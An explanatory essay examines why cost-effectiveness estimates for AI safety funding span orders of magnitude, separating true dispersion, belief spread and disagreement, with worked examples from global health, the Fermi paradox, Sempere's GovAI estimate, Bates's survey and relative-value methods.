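# Expert disagreement and real differences in the value of AI safety interventions

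## What does it mean to say that some interventions are a thousand times better than others?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on how AI models behave, tests for dangerous abilities, and efforts to shape laws and company practice. Philanthropists fund much of this work and must choose among the options. When people in the field estimate how much good each option does per dollar, their figures often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. A few research agendas may really be that much better than the rest, as some readers conclude, but the estimates alone don't show this, because they can differ widely for reasons unrelated to real differences in value.

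An intervention is any fundable way of pursuing a goal, such as a grant, a programme or a whole research agenda. Its cost-effectiveness is the good it does per unit of money or effort. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2013), compares two ways to spend $40,000 on blindness. Training a guide dog and its owner in the United States costs about that much, so the budget helps one person. Surgery for the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, costs less than $20 per patient cured in Africa, so the same budget cures more than 2,000 people. If everyone counts equally, the surgery is more than 2,000 times as cost-effective.

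Gaps this large are easier to describe in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold gap is two orders and a thousandfold gap is three. The gap between the guide dog and the surgery is a little over three orders.

A few very large values can also dominate a total. Suppose a foundation makes ten grants. Nine do 1 unit of good each and the tenth does 91, so the tenth supplies 91% of the total. The mean is 10, but the median is only 1. By contrast, the tallest of ten adults usually accounts for only a little more than a tenth of their combined height. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are common enough to supply much of the total.

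The usual model for quantities of this kind is the lognormal distribution. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, so deviations multiply or divide the value instead of adding to it or subtracting from it. In a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 and a log10 standard deviation of 1, a typical deviation is tenfold. About two thirds of the values lie between 1 and 100, and about 95% lie between 0.1 and 1,000. The mean is roughly 140, fourteen times the median, because the rare huge values raise it.

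### Where the claim comes from

The best-known evidence for very large differences comes from global health, where researchers can at least measure what they are trying to prevent. They use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are the years of life lost to early death plus the years lived with a disability multiplied by a weight for its severity. Someone who is deaf for ten years (weight 0.333) and then dies five years early has lost 5 + 10 × 0.333 = 8.33 DALYs.

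Ord took his figures from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 compendium with estimates for 108 health interventions. The worst averted 0.02 DALYs per $1,000 and the best averted 300, with a median of 5. The best was therefore about 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. If a funder split its money equally among all 108, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit. Even among five ways of fighting HIV and AIDS, education for high-risk groups was about 1,400 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS.

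Ord added that these are estimates and that the underlying values may vary less. But he pointed out that even if the best interventions were ten times worse than they look and the worst ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150.

Ten years later, Benjamin Todd looked for the same pattern in other fields in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), published by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good with their careers. He gathered all the datasets he could find, including ones on public health in Britain, some 370 social policies in the United States, about 20 ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and schooling in poorer countries. In the main datasets, the top 2.5% of interventions were about 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median and about 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. The log10 standard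 deviations ranged from 0.4, for ways of getting Americans to vote, to 1.13, for British public health, so one standard deviation was a factor of about 2.5 in the first case and about 13 in the second.

Ratios in the thousands depend mostly on the choice of baseline. The best intervention in Ord's data is 15,000 times as good as the worst and 60 times as good as the median, but only about 13 times as good as the mean, which is about 23 DALYs per $1,000. Todd argues that the mean is usually the fair baseline, because it is what you would get on average by picking at random. The worst intervention is a particularly poor baseline. As its value approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and if it does harm, "times better" has no meaning. This problem arises in practice, since about 19% of the American social policies left people worse off.

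Comparing interventions with the mean limits how large the ratio can be. If no intervention does harm, the top 2.5% can average at most 40 times the overall mean, and only if they do all the good. A ratio between 8 and 20 is large by that standard. People do not always say which baseline they are using. Todd cites a survey in which global health experts gave a median answer of 100 for the ratio between the best charity and the average one, and notes that the question did not specify whether "average" meant the mean or the median.

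Todd then lowers his own figures. A measured effect is the true effect plus noise, and the interventions at the top of a list are probably there partly by luck. If they were measured again, they would tend to look worse, an effect called regression to the mean. Other factors can make the data understate the differences (some organisations carry out the same programme much better than others, for example), but on balance he thinks the data overstate them. His corrected guess is that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, with the lower end more likely.

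The correction is a guess, and its size depends heavily on how noisy the estimates are. Todd reports a calculation by the researcher Greg Lewis, in which a correlation of 0.9 between estimates and true values cuts the apparent value of the top interventions by about half. When Todd repeated it with a correlation of 0.5, the value fell by a factor of 50. He did have one real case to draw on, in which the charity evaluator GiveWell's later figure for malaria nets was about one-fifteenth of the original.

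### Three kinds of spread

Todd's datasets mostly contain one figure per intervention, derived from studies. AI safety has very little such evidence, so its figures are largely people's judgements. These can vary both between interventions and between the people judging the same intervention.

In the invented table below, three people rate three agendas on a common scale of good done per $1 million. Interpretability is research into what goes on inside an AI model, evaluations are tests of what a model can and will do, and policy research is work on rules for AI companies. Each cell gives the person's best guess, then a range they think is 90% likely to contain the true value.

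| Agenda | Lena | Marco | Priya | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 (0.1 to 1,000) | 300 (3 to 30,000) | 2 (0.02 to 200) | 30 |
| Evaluations | 20 (0.2 to 2,000) | 100 (1 to 10,000) | 4 (0.04 to 400) | 60 |
| Policy research | 5 (0.05 to 500) | 500 (5 to 50,000) | 1 (0.01 to 100) | 20 |

True dispersion is how much the actual values of different interventions differ from one another. The last column lists these values, which real funders never see. They range from 20 to 60, so the best agenda is three times as good as the worst.

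Belief spread is the width of one person's probability distribution for the value of one intervention. Lena's best guess for interpretability is 10, but her range runs from 0.1 to 1,000, a factor of 10,000. That factor reflects how uncertain she is about the value of interpretability, not how much better she thinks it is than something else.

Disagreement is how much people's estimates of the same intervention differ, so you can see it by comparing the numbers in a row. Priya's best guess for policy research is 1 and Marco's is 500, so at least one of them is badly wrong.

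In this table, a funder who moved money from the worst agenda to the best would only triple the good it did. The numbers in the three people's columns vary far more, from 0.01 to 50,000, a ratio of five million. The best guesses alone run from 1 to 500, which a reader could mistake for a five-hundredfold difference between agendas. A funder who took Marco's advice would put everything into policy research, which is the worst of the three.

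Wide ranges and strong disagreement are compatible with both small and large true differences, so it would also be a mistake to conclude from them that the agendas are about equally valuable. Suppose the actual values were 150 for interpretability, 3 for evaluations and 20 for policy research. All of them still fall inside all three people's ranges, and nobody's estimates have changed, but the best agenda is now fifty times as good as the worst.

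### What an intervention was worth beforehand

The heading "actual value" could refer to an intervention's realised value, which is what it turns out to have been worth, or its expected value, which is what it is worth on average given the evidence available beforehand.

Todd uses a lottery to show how much actual payoffs can differ from expected value. A thousand people buy tickets and one of them wins. If the prize is $900, one ticket returns $900 and the other 999 return nothing. Before the draw, though, every ticket had a one in a thousand chance of winning, so each was worth 90 cents and nobody could have done better by choosing carefully. Todd suggests that something similar may have happened in his datasets, with many interventions looking about equally promising at the start and only a handful succeeding.

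The eradication of smallpox is a good real example. Ord estimates that it cost about $1.5 billion in 2013 money and saved more than 100 million lives, which comes to less than $15 a life, better than anything in the 2006 compendium. But Todd points out that success was never guaranteed. A funder deciding whether to join the campaign at the outset would have had to account for the chance of failure, so the expected value was lower than the value actually achieved.

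Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, calls its approach "hits-based". It judges grants by their expected value, and it anticipates that some will achieve nothing, many will do about as well as expected, and a few will account for a disproportionate share of the good. Realised values could be this unequal even if every grant was an equally good bet at the outset, or they could be unequal because a few grants were much better bets from the beginning. The difference matters because a funder can only choose grants using what it can find out beforehand.

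### From wide estimates to wide differences

Todd's range of 3 to 10 covers interventions whose effects can be measured in advance. That excludes most research, advocacy and lobbying, and nearly all of AI safety. For a field that includes such work, Todd widens the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. He thinks it is defensible to say that the best interventions in a field are about 10 times as good as the mean, and perhaps as much as 100 times.

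Todd acknowledges that the extra factor is "mostly based on my impression" of the cost-effectiveness estimates people have made for such work. He adds that by definition it cannot rest on actual data, and that the true variation could be much larger or much smaller. He also expects some widening because many of the greatest successes in the history of philanthropy involved advocacy, policy change or basic research. But that is a record of realised value, and it doesn't show how well anyone could have identified those successes in advance.

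So we need to check whether a wide spread in estimates of unmeasurable work means that the work itself differs widely in value. Estimates collected from Lena, Marco and Priya would also look enormously spread out, but nearly all of the spread in the first version of their table was belief spread and disagreement. Todd's impression may still be correct. Some people argue on other grounds that even charities with measurable results differ by much less than the headline ratios, and others argue that the gaps are larger than he allows.

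A lot of money now depends on the answer. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. One recent grant gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. More may come from the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic, who say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and that only a tiny number of people can vet the opportunities.

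Suppose a funder has $1 billion, and ignore diminishing returns to funding any one agenda. If the best agenda the funder can identify is worth 1.2 times the average, choosing it over a random pick is like having an extra $200 million. If it is worth ten times the average, choosing it is like having an extra $9 billion, and it would be worth hiring every competent grantmaker in the world and waiting months for their verdicts. If it is worth only 1.2 times the average, a long delay could easily lose more value than the better choice adds.

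Coefficient Giving has had to take a position in practice on how much interventions differ in value. It has shortened its investigations and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also expects to keep turning down good proposals so that it can prioritise its "most important bets". Quick decisions do little harm if the proposals are of similar worth, or if a grantmaker can easily spot the outstanding ones. Turning down good proposals makes most sense if the remaining bets are much better and someone can identify them before they are funded.

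## Why do Fermi estimates of AI safety work come out so wide?

Nobody can run a trial to find out whether a research grant prevented a catastrophe. People who want a number usually break the question into steps, guess a value for each step and multiply the values. This is called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. For a grant to a safety research group, the steps might be the chance that dangerous AI arrives soon, the chance that the group's results apply to it, the chance that the company building it uses those results, and how much using them lowers the risk.

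All of those guesses are uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. Someone who is only moderately unsure about each step can end up with an estimate for a single grant that spans a factor of a hundred or more, before comparing it with anything else.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Suppose an intervention's value V is the product of five factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

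log V = log a + log b + log c + log d + log e

If the factors are independent, meaning that knowing one gives you no information about the others, the variance of the sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the five variances added together.

If an estimate multiplies five independent lognormal factors, each with a 90% interval that spans tenfold, such as 3% to 30%, then each interval is one unit wide on a log10 scale. A normal distribution's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so each factor has a log10 standard deviation of 1/3.29, or about 0.30, and a variance of about 0.092. The five variances add up to 0.46, which gives the product a log10 standard deviation of 0.68. The product's 90% interval is therefore 3.29 × 0.68 = 2.24 orders of magnitude wide, a factor of about 170.

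If the median is 100 units of good, the interval runs from about 8 to about 1,300, and the mean is about 340. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by exp((2.303 × s)²/2), where s is the log10 standard deviation. With s = 0.68, that factor is 3.4.

Multiplying the five lowest values together, and then the five highest, would give a 100,000-fold range, which is too wide if the factors are independent, because a high value for one usually offsets a low value for another. The chance that all five fall below the bottom of their intervals is about 3 in 10 million. In general, n independent factors of this kind give a range of 10 to the power √n, so nine give a 1,000-fold range and sixteen give a 10,000-fold range. If whatever makes one factor high also makes the others high, the range is wider.

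A two-factor model in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, illustrates the rule. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. Sempere estimates the cost of removing one basis point of existential risk by dividing the money available for reducing it ($3 billion to $15 billion, a fivefold range) by the total risk (7% to 30%, a bit over fourfold). Pairing the extremes would give a 21-fold range, but his simulation gives $1.49 million to $13.2 million, about ninefold. Sempere remarks elsewhere in the piece that multiplying many wide distributions often produces a narrower one. Here the result is narrower than the 21-fold range but still wider than either input.

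The central limit theorem implies that the sum of the logs also tends towards a normal distribution as the number of factors grows, whatever shape the individual factors have, provided that none dominates. If log V is normal, V is lognormal. So anyone who multiplies enough independent guesses will get a skewed curve with a long right tail, even if none of the quantities they are guessing has a heavy tail in reality.

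That curve looks very much like the ones from global health. The five guesses gave a log10 standard deviation of 0.68. Todd's appendix for 80,000 Hours gives 0.96 across the interventions in the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities* and 0.73 across those in the third. In the third edition, the mean is about four times the median (17 DALYs averted per $1,000 against 4), which is also close to the 3.4 above.

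The global health curve shows many interventions, so if the estimates are right, a funder can move money from the low end to the high end. The AI safety curve shows only the spread of beliefs about a single true value, which lies somewhere on the curve, and the funder can't choose where.

### Thirty orders of magnitude for one galaxy

The best-known study of what happens when people ignore this kind of uncertainty is about aliens. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, took up a puzzle that Fermi raised in 1950. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. (Ord is the same philosopher who compared guide dogs with eye surgery.)

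The Drake equation is the usual way to estimate N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. It multiplies the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Most people who use it put in a single best guess for each factor.

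Sandberg and colleagues use a toy model to show the problem. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life arising at each star, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying these guesses gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that makes 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10^44, so an empty galaxy would be very hard to explain.

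A Monte Carlo simulation draws each factor at random from its range, multiplies the nine draws, and repeats this many times. The galaxy turns out empty 21% of the time. The average expected number of civilisations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. But a minority of very crowded galaxies raises the average far above the median, which is only about 9. The top of the 90% interval is roughly 17,000 times the bottom.

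Sandberg and colleagues then turned to published estimates of N, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, with 64% above 100. They split these estimates into their factors, then repeatedly picked one published value at random for each factor and multiplied the picks. The resulting synthetic estimates had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, with a lower tail more than 30 orders of magnitude long. About 30% were below 1, and 10% were so low that we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

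They also ran a version with their own judgements of the science. The biggest unknown was the rate at which life starts from chemistry, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the chance of N being below 1 was 52%. The result wasn't quite lognormal, because there were only seven factors and the rate of life starting dominated the rest. They concluded that an empty sky shouldn't surprise us, so there is no paradox to explain.

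The paper's range of 30 orders of magnitude describes uncertainty about the number of civilisations in one galaxy, not variation between galaxies. Most of the uncertainty in the second version comes from not knowing how easily life begins, and chemistry works the same way everywhere. If we could visit a thousand similar galaxies, we might find that they were all teeming with civilisations or all nearly empty. In either case, the range would have fairly described our uncertainty before the visit.

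### One research centre, with and without ranges

Sempere made the same kind of calculation for AI safety in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). Most of the piece is about how six researchers valued the grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but near the end he tries a different method on one recipient, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University. He supposes that GovAI's work might help if Google's London lab, DeepMind, is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.

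Sempere gave each step a point value and then a range. The last column below shows how much of the product's variance, on a log scale, comes from each range.

| Step | Point value | 90% interval | Share of log variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 33% |
| It happens in Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 7% |
| DeepMind builds it, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | under 1% |
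| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well | 5 points (50% to 55%) | 0.1 to 10 points | 60% |

The point values multiply to 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.162%, or about 16 basis points of existential risk. Sempere reports half of that, 0.081%. He seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50% chance of things going well, which the rise from 50% to 55% already accounts for.

Sempere then switched to ranges, citing the Fermi paradox paper as his reason. He reports 0.52%, which he says is about six times his first answer. But rerunning his ranges gives a mean of about 0.052%, so he probably misplaced a decimal point. The median is about 0.011%, and the 90% interval runs from roughly 0.0006% to 0.2%, a span of about 380-fold. With both slips corrected, the estimate with ranges is a third of the point estimate. The main reason is that he changed his mind about GovAI's influence as he went along,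 as he says in a note in the code. His point value for that step was 5 percentage points, while the middle of his range, on a log scale, is 1 percentage point.

The errors don't much affect his conclusion that GovAI looked like an outstanding opportunity. He used another forum writer's view that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. At that price, even the corrected median of about 1.1 basis points would be worth at least $110 million, and the 2018 grant was for $429,770. It is a little alarming that a tenfold error can pass unnoticed, but a result ten times too high doesn't look odd when the range is 380-fold wide.

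The corrected distribution describes one person's uncertainty about one research centre, yet its log10 standard deviation is about 0.79, between the 0.73 and 0.96 that Todd found across whole collections of health interventions. Most of that uncertainty comes from the last row of the table. Sempere's main evidence for that row is that Allan Dafoe, who used to run GovAI, had become DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance. Sempere calls the method "very crude".

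### Turning disagreement into a distribution

Sempere supplied his own ranges. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates (2022) used the other method from the Fermi paradox paper and built a distribution from different people's answers. He estimated the chance that an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe, given that someone builds AGI. This probability is a factor in nearly every estimate of what AI safety work is worth, though it isn't itself the value of an intervention.

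Bates adapted a six-step model from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Bates dropped Carlsmith's step about whether someone builds AGI, because the question already assumed it, and added one to exclude catastrophes that people order deliberately. The six steps are roughly that people have strong incentives to build such systems, safe ones are harder to build than unsafe ones, nobody deliberately orders the catastrophe, the systems gain the means to do great damage, this escalates until humanity loses control, and the loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people, recruited from online communities interested in AI risk, for a probability for each step. The averages ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gives 18.7%.

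Bates then created 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. The headline risk was 1.6%. Just over half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

Low answers affect a product of probabilities more than high ones do. Bates points out that four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth step at 100% can't raise that. But commenters on *'Dissolving' AI Risk* worked out that the change from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of average, not from this effect.

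The 1.6% is a geometric mean, which you get by multiplying n numbers and taking the nth root. It is much lower than an ordinary mean when the numbers are very spread out. For example, the geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10, while their ordinary mean is 50.5. Bates applied it to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and converted the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of Bates's 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%. A commenter noted that finding this didn't require a simulation, since with independent draws you can average each step and multiply the averages. Bates tried this and got 9.74%, with the small gap probably due to missing answers. The original 18.7% also came from geometric means of odds, but these were taken for each step before multiplying, which raises the figure because most of the answers were high.

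If the forecasts described possible worlds and their probabilities, the overall risk would have to be the ordinary mean. Another commenter showed that 1.6% is too low, because Bates's results put a 7.6% chance on worlds where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall risk.

It was reasonable to distrust the mean in the case of aliens because the question was whether the number of civilisations is zero, which the mean doesn't show. Bates borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised by an empty sky. Now suppose the coin flip determines whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%. Before you see the result, your risk is the mean, 18%, and you need that number to decide how much to pay for protection.

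Bates replied that the distribution still matters, and gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Suppose you learn that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area, and that those have a 50% chance of fire while the rest have a 1% chance. You would want to find out which kind you own, because you would sell a badly wired house and do nothing about any other. This is a good argument for keeping the distribution when it reflects a fact that somebody could discover.

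It is unclear what Bates's distribution measures. One commenter imagined two respondents who would both answer "50%". The first thinks our survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, so the risk is 50% whatever we learn before then. The second thinks making AI safe is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, and can't tell which. Surveying only people like the first would produce the same curve as surveying only people like the second, though only the second group believes there are high-risk and low-risk worlds to tell apart. I think this objection rules out reading the curve as showing how risk varies across possible worlds, because Bates never asked respondents for a range.

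The curve reflects disagreement between respondents, but it mixes their answers to different steps. Some of the synthetic forecasters combine one person's optimism about the second step with another's pessimism about the fifth, which gives a set of views that nobody in the survey held. The answers also weren't independent. Ten of the 42 people gave at least one probability below 10%, and five of those gave two or more, which is more overlap than Bates would have expected by chance. The essay warns that correlated answers undermine the method. A few sceptics had a lot of influence on the result. When Bates reran the model without the lowest 10% of answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

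### Models from 2025 and 2026

Estimates like these reach donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates in its work, according to a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025).

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem Hassan, 2026) is a recent public example, written by a first-year university student choosing a career. It multiplies a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe by a 5% cut in that risk for each doubling of total research effort, then by one graduate's share of that effort (1.7 researcher-years out of about 15,000). It then applies a 30% allowance for whether someone else would have done the job just as well, and multiplies by about 90 billion present and future people. It concludes that one career is worth about as much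 as $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's top charities.

In May, a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group that Hassan had credited with the 0.75%, pointed out that the group's real figure was 25%. Hassan added a correction and suggested that the error came from using an AI model to find sources. If nothing else in the calculation changes, the corrected figure makes the career 33 times as valuable, at about $450 million.

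Even without the mistake, the sources for that one factor disagree widely. Hassan cites a forecasting tournament in which people with strong track records put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and specialists put it at 3%. Samotsvety's 25% is 66 times the lower of those figures. The benefit of doubling research effort is a guess, because nobody has measured it, and Hassan says it largely determines whether the whole field lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3. Readers can change the inputs in the accompanying calculator, but the printed answer of $13.6 million doesn't show how much it depends on them.

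Commenters also noticed that the model doesn't allow for safety research doing harm. One of them thinks much past work did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. All lognormal models have this limitation, because a lognormal quantity can be tiny but never negative. A 90% interval of 1 to 1,000 can therefore look cautious while ruling out the possibility that a grant makes things worse.

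In a piece published in 2026 but written some years earlier for SoGive, a charity evaluator, Sempere says that the AI safety community may have had a negative effect overall, but he models only the positive part. His inputs are the amount by which the community has reduced existential risk (0.01% to 2%), its size (300 to 10,000 people), the yearly cost per person ($70,000 to $150,000) and the average length of their careers so far (3 to 7 years). These give a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk removed, a nearly 700-fold range. SoGive added a note suggesting that all four inputs might need changing.

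The average from this model depends heavily on whether you calculate the cost per basis point or the basis points per dollar. The mean cost of a basis point is $93.8 billion, while the median is $26.7 million. The mean is so high because in some runs the community has achieved almost nothing, which makes the cost per basis point enormous. For the number of basis points that $1 million buys, the mean is 0.136 and the median is 0.037, a ratio of 3.6. A mean of 0.136 corresponds to about $7.4 million per basis point, less than a ten-thousandth of $93.8 billion. The second measure is more useful to a funder with a fixed budget because it gives the expected amount of good the money will do.

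If you treat the four inputs as lognormal, about two thirds of the log variance comes from the first one, the amount by which the whole community has reduced the risk. Anyone using this model to compare two research agendas would have to enter the same unknown number for both.

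## When does a wide belief imply wide differences between interventions?

If Sempere's figure for how much the AI safety community has reduced existential risk is ten times too high, the estimates built on it for any two agendas are also ten times too high, and the ratio between them doesn't change. So to work out how far apart two agendas are, you need to know how much of their uncertainty is shared, as well as how wide the belief about each one is.

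### What cancels when you compare two interventions

You can split the value of an intervention into two parts. The shared factor contains everything uncertain that raises or lowers the value of all the compared interventions together. The specific factor contains everything that affects this intervention alone. On a log scale the two parts add up:

log V₁ = S + e₁

log V₂ = S + e₂

Here S is the log of the shared factor, and e₁ and e₂ are the logs of the specific factors, which are independent of S and of each other. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the log of the ratio between the two values:

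log (V₁ / V₂) = e₁ − e₂

The shared factor S cancels, so uncertainty about S doesn't affect how many times better one intervention is than the other.

The invented raters from earlier show the same thing. Lena's best guesses for interpretability, evaluations and policy research were 10, 20 and 5, and Priya's were 2, 4 and 1. Each of Lena's guesses is five times Priya's, but both think evaluations are twice as good as interpretability and four times as good as policy research. They would rank the agendas identically, though they might argue about whether AI safety deserves a budget. Marco, who guessed 300, 100 and 500, disagrees with them about the ratios too.

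Now suppose that two interventions look equally good, and that your belief about each has a log10 standard deviation of 0.95, which makes the 90% interval about 1,300-fold wide. That uncertainty could be mostly shared or mostly specific:

| | Mostly shared | Mostly specific |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the shared factor | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of the specific factor | 0.3 | 0.9 |
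| 90% interval for one intervention | 1,300-fold | 1,300-fold |
| 90% interval for the ratio of the two | 5-fold either way | 120-fold either way |
| Chance that they differ more than tenfold | 2% | 43% |

In both columns, the variances of the two parts add up to 0.9² + 0.3² = 0.90, so the total standard deviation is 0.95. Only the specific variances, one for each intervention, affect the ratio. In the first column, the standard deviation of the log ratio is √2 × 0.3 = 0.42. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is 0.70 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5. So the first intervention is probably between a fifth as good as the second and five times as good. In the second column, the same calculation with 0.9 gives 2.09 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 120.

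A reader who sees only the 1,300-fold interval has no way of telling which column applies.

### Storing estimates as ratios

Most published estimates leave this information out, because they give each intervention its own range in some common unit. Ozzie Gooen and colleagues at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) give an example. Suppose you try to value $1 for an average person in minutes of healthy life, and can only narrow it down to between 0.001 and 100 minutes. Then $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500 minutes. Someone who saw only these two ranges and treated them as unrelated would conclude that $5 is worth between 0.0015 and 17,000 times as much as $1, and that there is more than a one in three chance that $1 is worth more than $5. In fact, $5 is worth about five times as much, because both ranges depend on the same unknown exchange rate between dollars and minutes.

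QURI proposes storing the ratios themselves, in what it calls relative value functions. Each is a piece of code that takes the names of two items and returns a probability distribution for the value of the first divided by the value of the second. One demonstration covers four items: $1, $5, a 0.001% chance of death and a 0.005% chance of death. The modeller specifies that $5 is worth 4.8 to 5 times as much as $1, that the larger risk is 4.9 to 5 times as bad as the smaller one, and that avoiding the smaller risk is worth $10 to $100,000. The code fills in the other comparisons. When it compares the two risks, it uses the same random draws for the price of a risk in both, so the price cancels out and the ratio stays close to 5. Comparisons between $5 and either risk rightly remain very uncertain.

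The same property makes relative estimates less sensitive to changes of mind about the stakes. Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* notes, crediting Gooen, that if we learn the future is larger or smaller than we thought, the value of every grant changes but the ratios between grants may hardly change. QURI similarly points out that two people can disagree about whether climate change matters more than nuclear war and still agree about which climate projects are better.

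A ratio can hide disagreement about whether projects do harm. Two people might agree that one project has three times the effect of another, and so give the same ratio of 3, while disagreeing about whether both effects are good. QURI suggests keeping a joint distribution for the values in such cases, which preserves the signs. A commenter objected that working out the joint distribution is the hard part, and that the money example is easy because the relationships in it are so simple. This is a serious difficulty for AI safety, because somebody has to decide which uncertainties two research agendas share before any code can cancel them.

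### Which inputs are shared?

Most of the inputs to an AI safety estimate are easy to sort roughly.

| Input | Kind | Effect on a comparison between agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Mostly shared | Mostly cancels |
| Size of what is at stake | Shared | Cancels |
| Chance that this project works | Specific | Stays |
| Chance that someone else would have done it anyway | Specific | Stays |
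| When powerful AI arrives | Mixed | Favours some agendas over others |
| Which kind of catastrophe is most likely | Mixed | Favours some agendas over others |

Whether a factor is shared depends on which options you are comparing. Hassan's career estimate, for example, counts about 90 billion present and future people. Someone who counts only the 8 billion or so alive today would cut the value of every AI safety career by a factor of eleven. That wouldn't affect a graduate's choice between two such careers, but it would matter for a choice between AI safety and malaria nets, because the value of nets doesn't depend on those future people in the same way.

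Timelines can affect the value of different interventions in opposite ways. If powerful AI arrives in two years, a project that needs ten years of basic research is worth very little, while money for tests that companies can use next month is worth more than if AI arrived later. Suppose we move a tenth of the total variance in the mostly shared case above from the shared factor to timelines. The uncertainty about each intervention alone stays the same. But if early arrival helps one intervention exactly as much as it hurts the other, the 90% interval for the ratio of their values widens from 5-fold to 16-fold in either direction. A mixed factor like this widens the interval more than a specific factor of the same size would, because it moves the two values in opposite directions.

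Sempere's estimate for GovAI combines the group's own influence with steps about when AGI arrives, in which country and at which company. If a second group also works through DeepMind and its own influence is equally uncertain, the steps about 2030, Britain and DeepMind apply equally to both groups and cancel when the two estimates are compared. The 90% interval for the ratio of the estimates is then about 26-fold either way, compared with about 67-fold if they are treated as unrelated. Even 26-fold is probably too wide, because part of the uncertainty about GovAI's influence is about whether any outside adviser can change what an AI company does, and both groups share that uncertainty.

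The steps about Britain and DeepMind wouldn't cancel if we compared GovAI with a group that works through an American company. If that company wins the race, GovAI's work loses much of its value in this model and the other group's work gains some.

### Disagreement about the level of risk

The chance of an AI catastrophe gets more attention than any other input, and people disagree about it enormously. The figures below come from several places. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the average on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The figures for the expert panel and for AI models come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave his own estimate. The two extremes appear in a survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree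 on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Effectively zero |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | AI's contribution to the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| Panel of AI experts, median, May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 5% |
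| Four AI models, median, September 2026 | The same | 12.3% |
| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |
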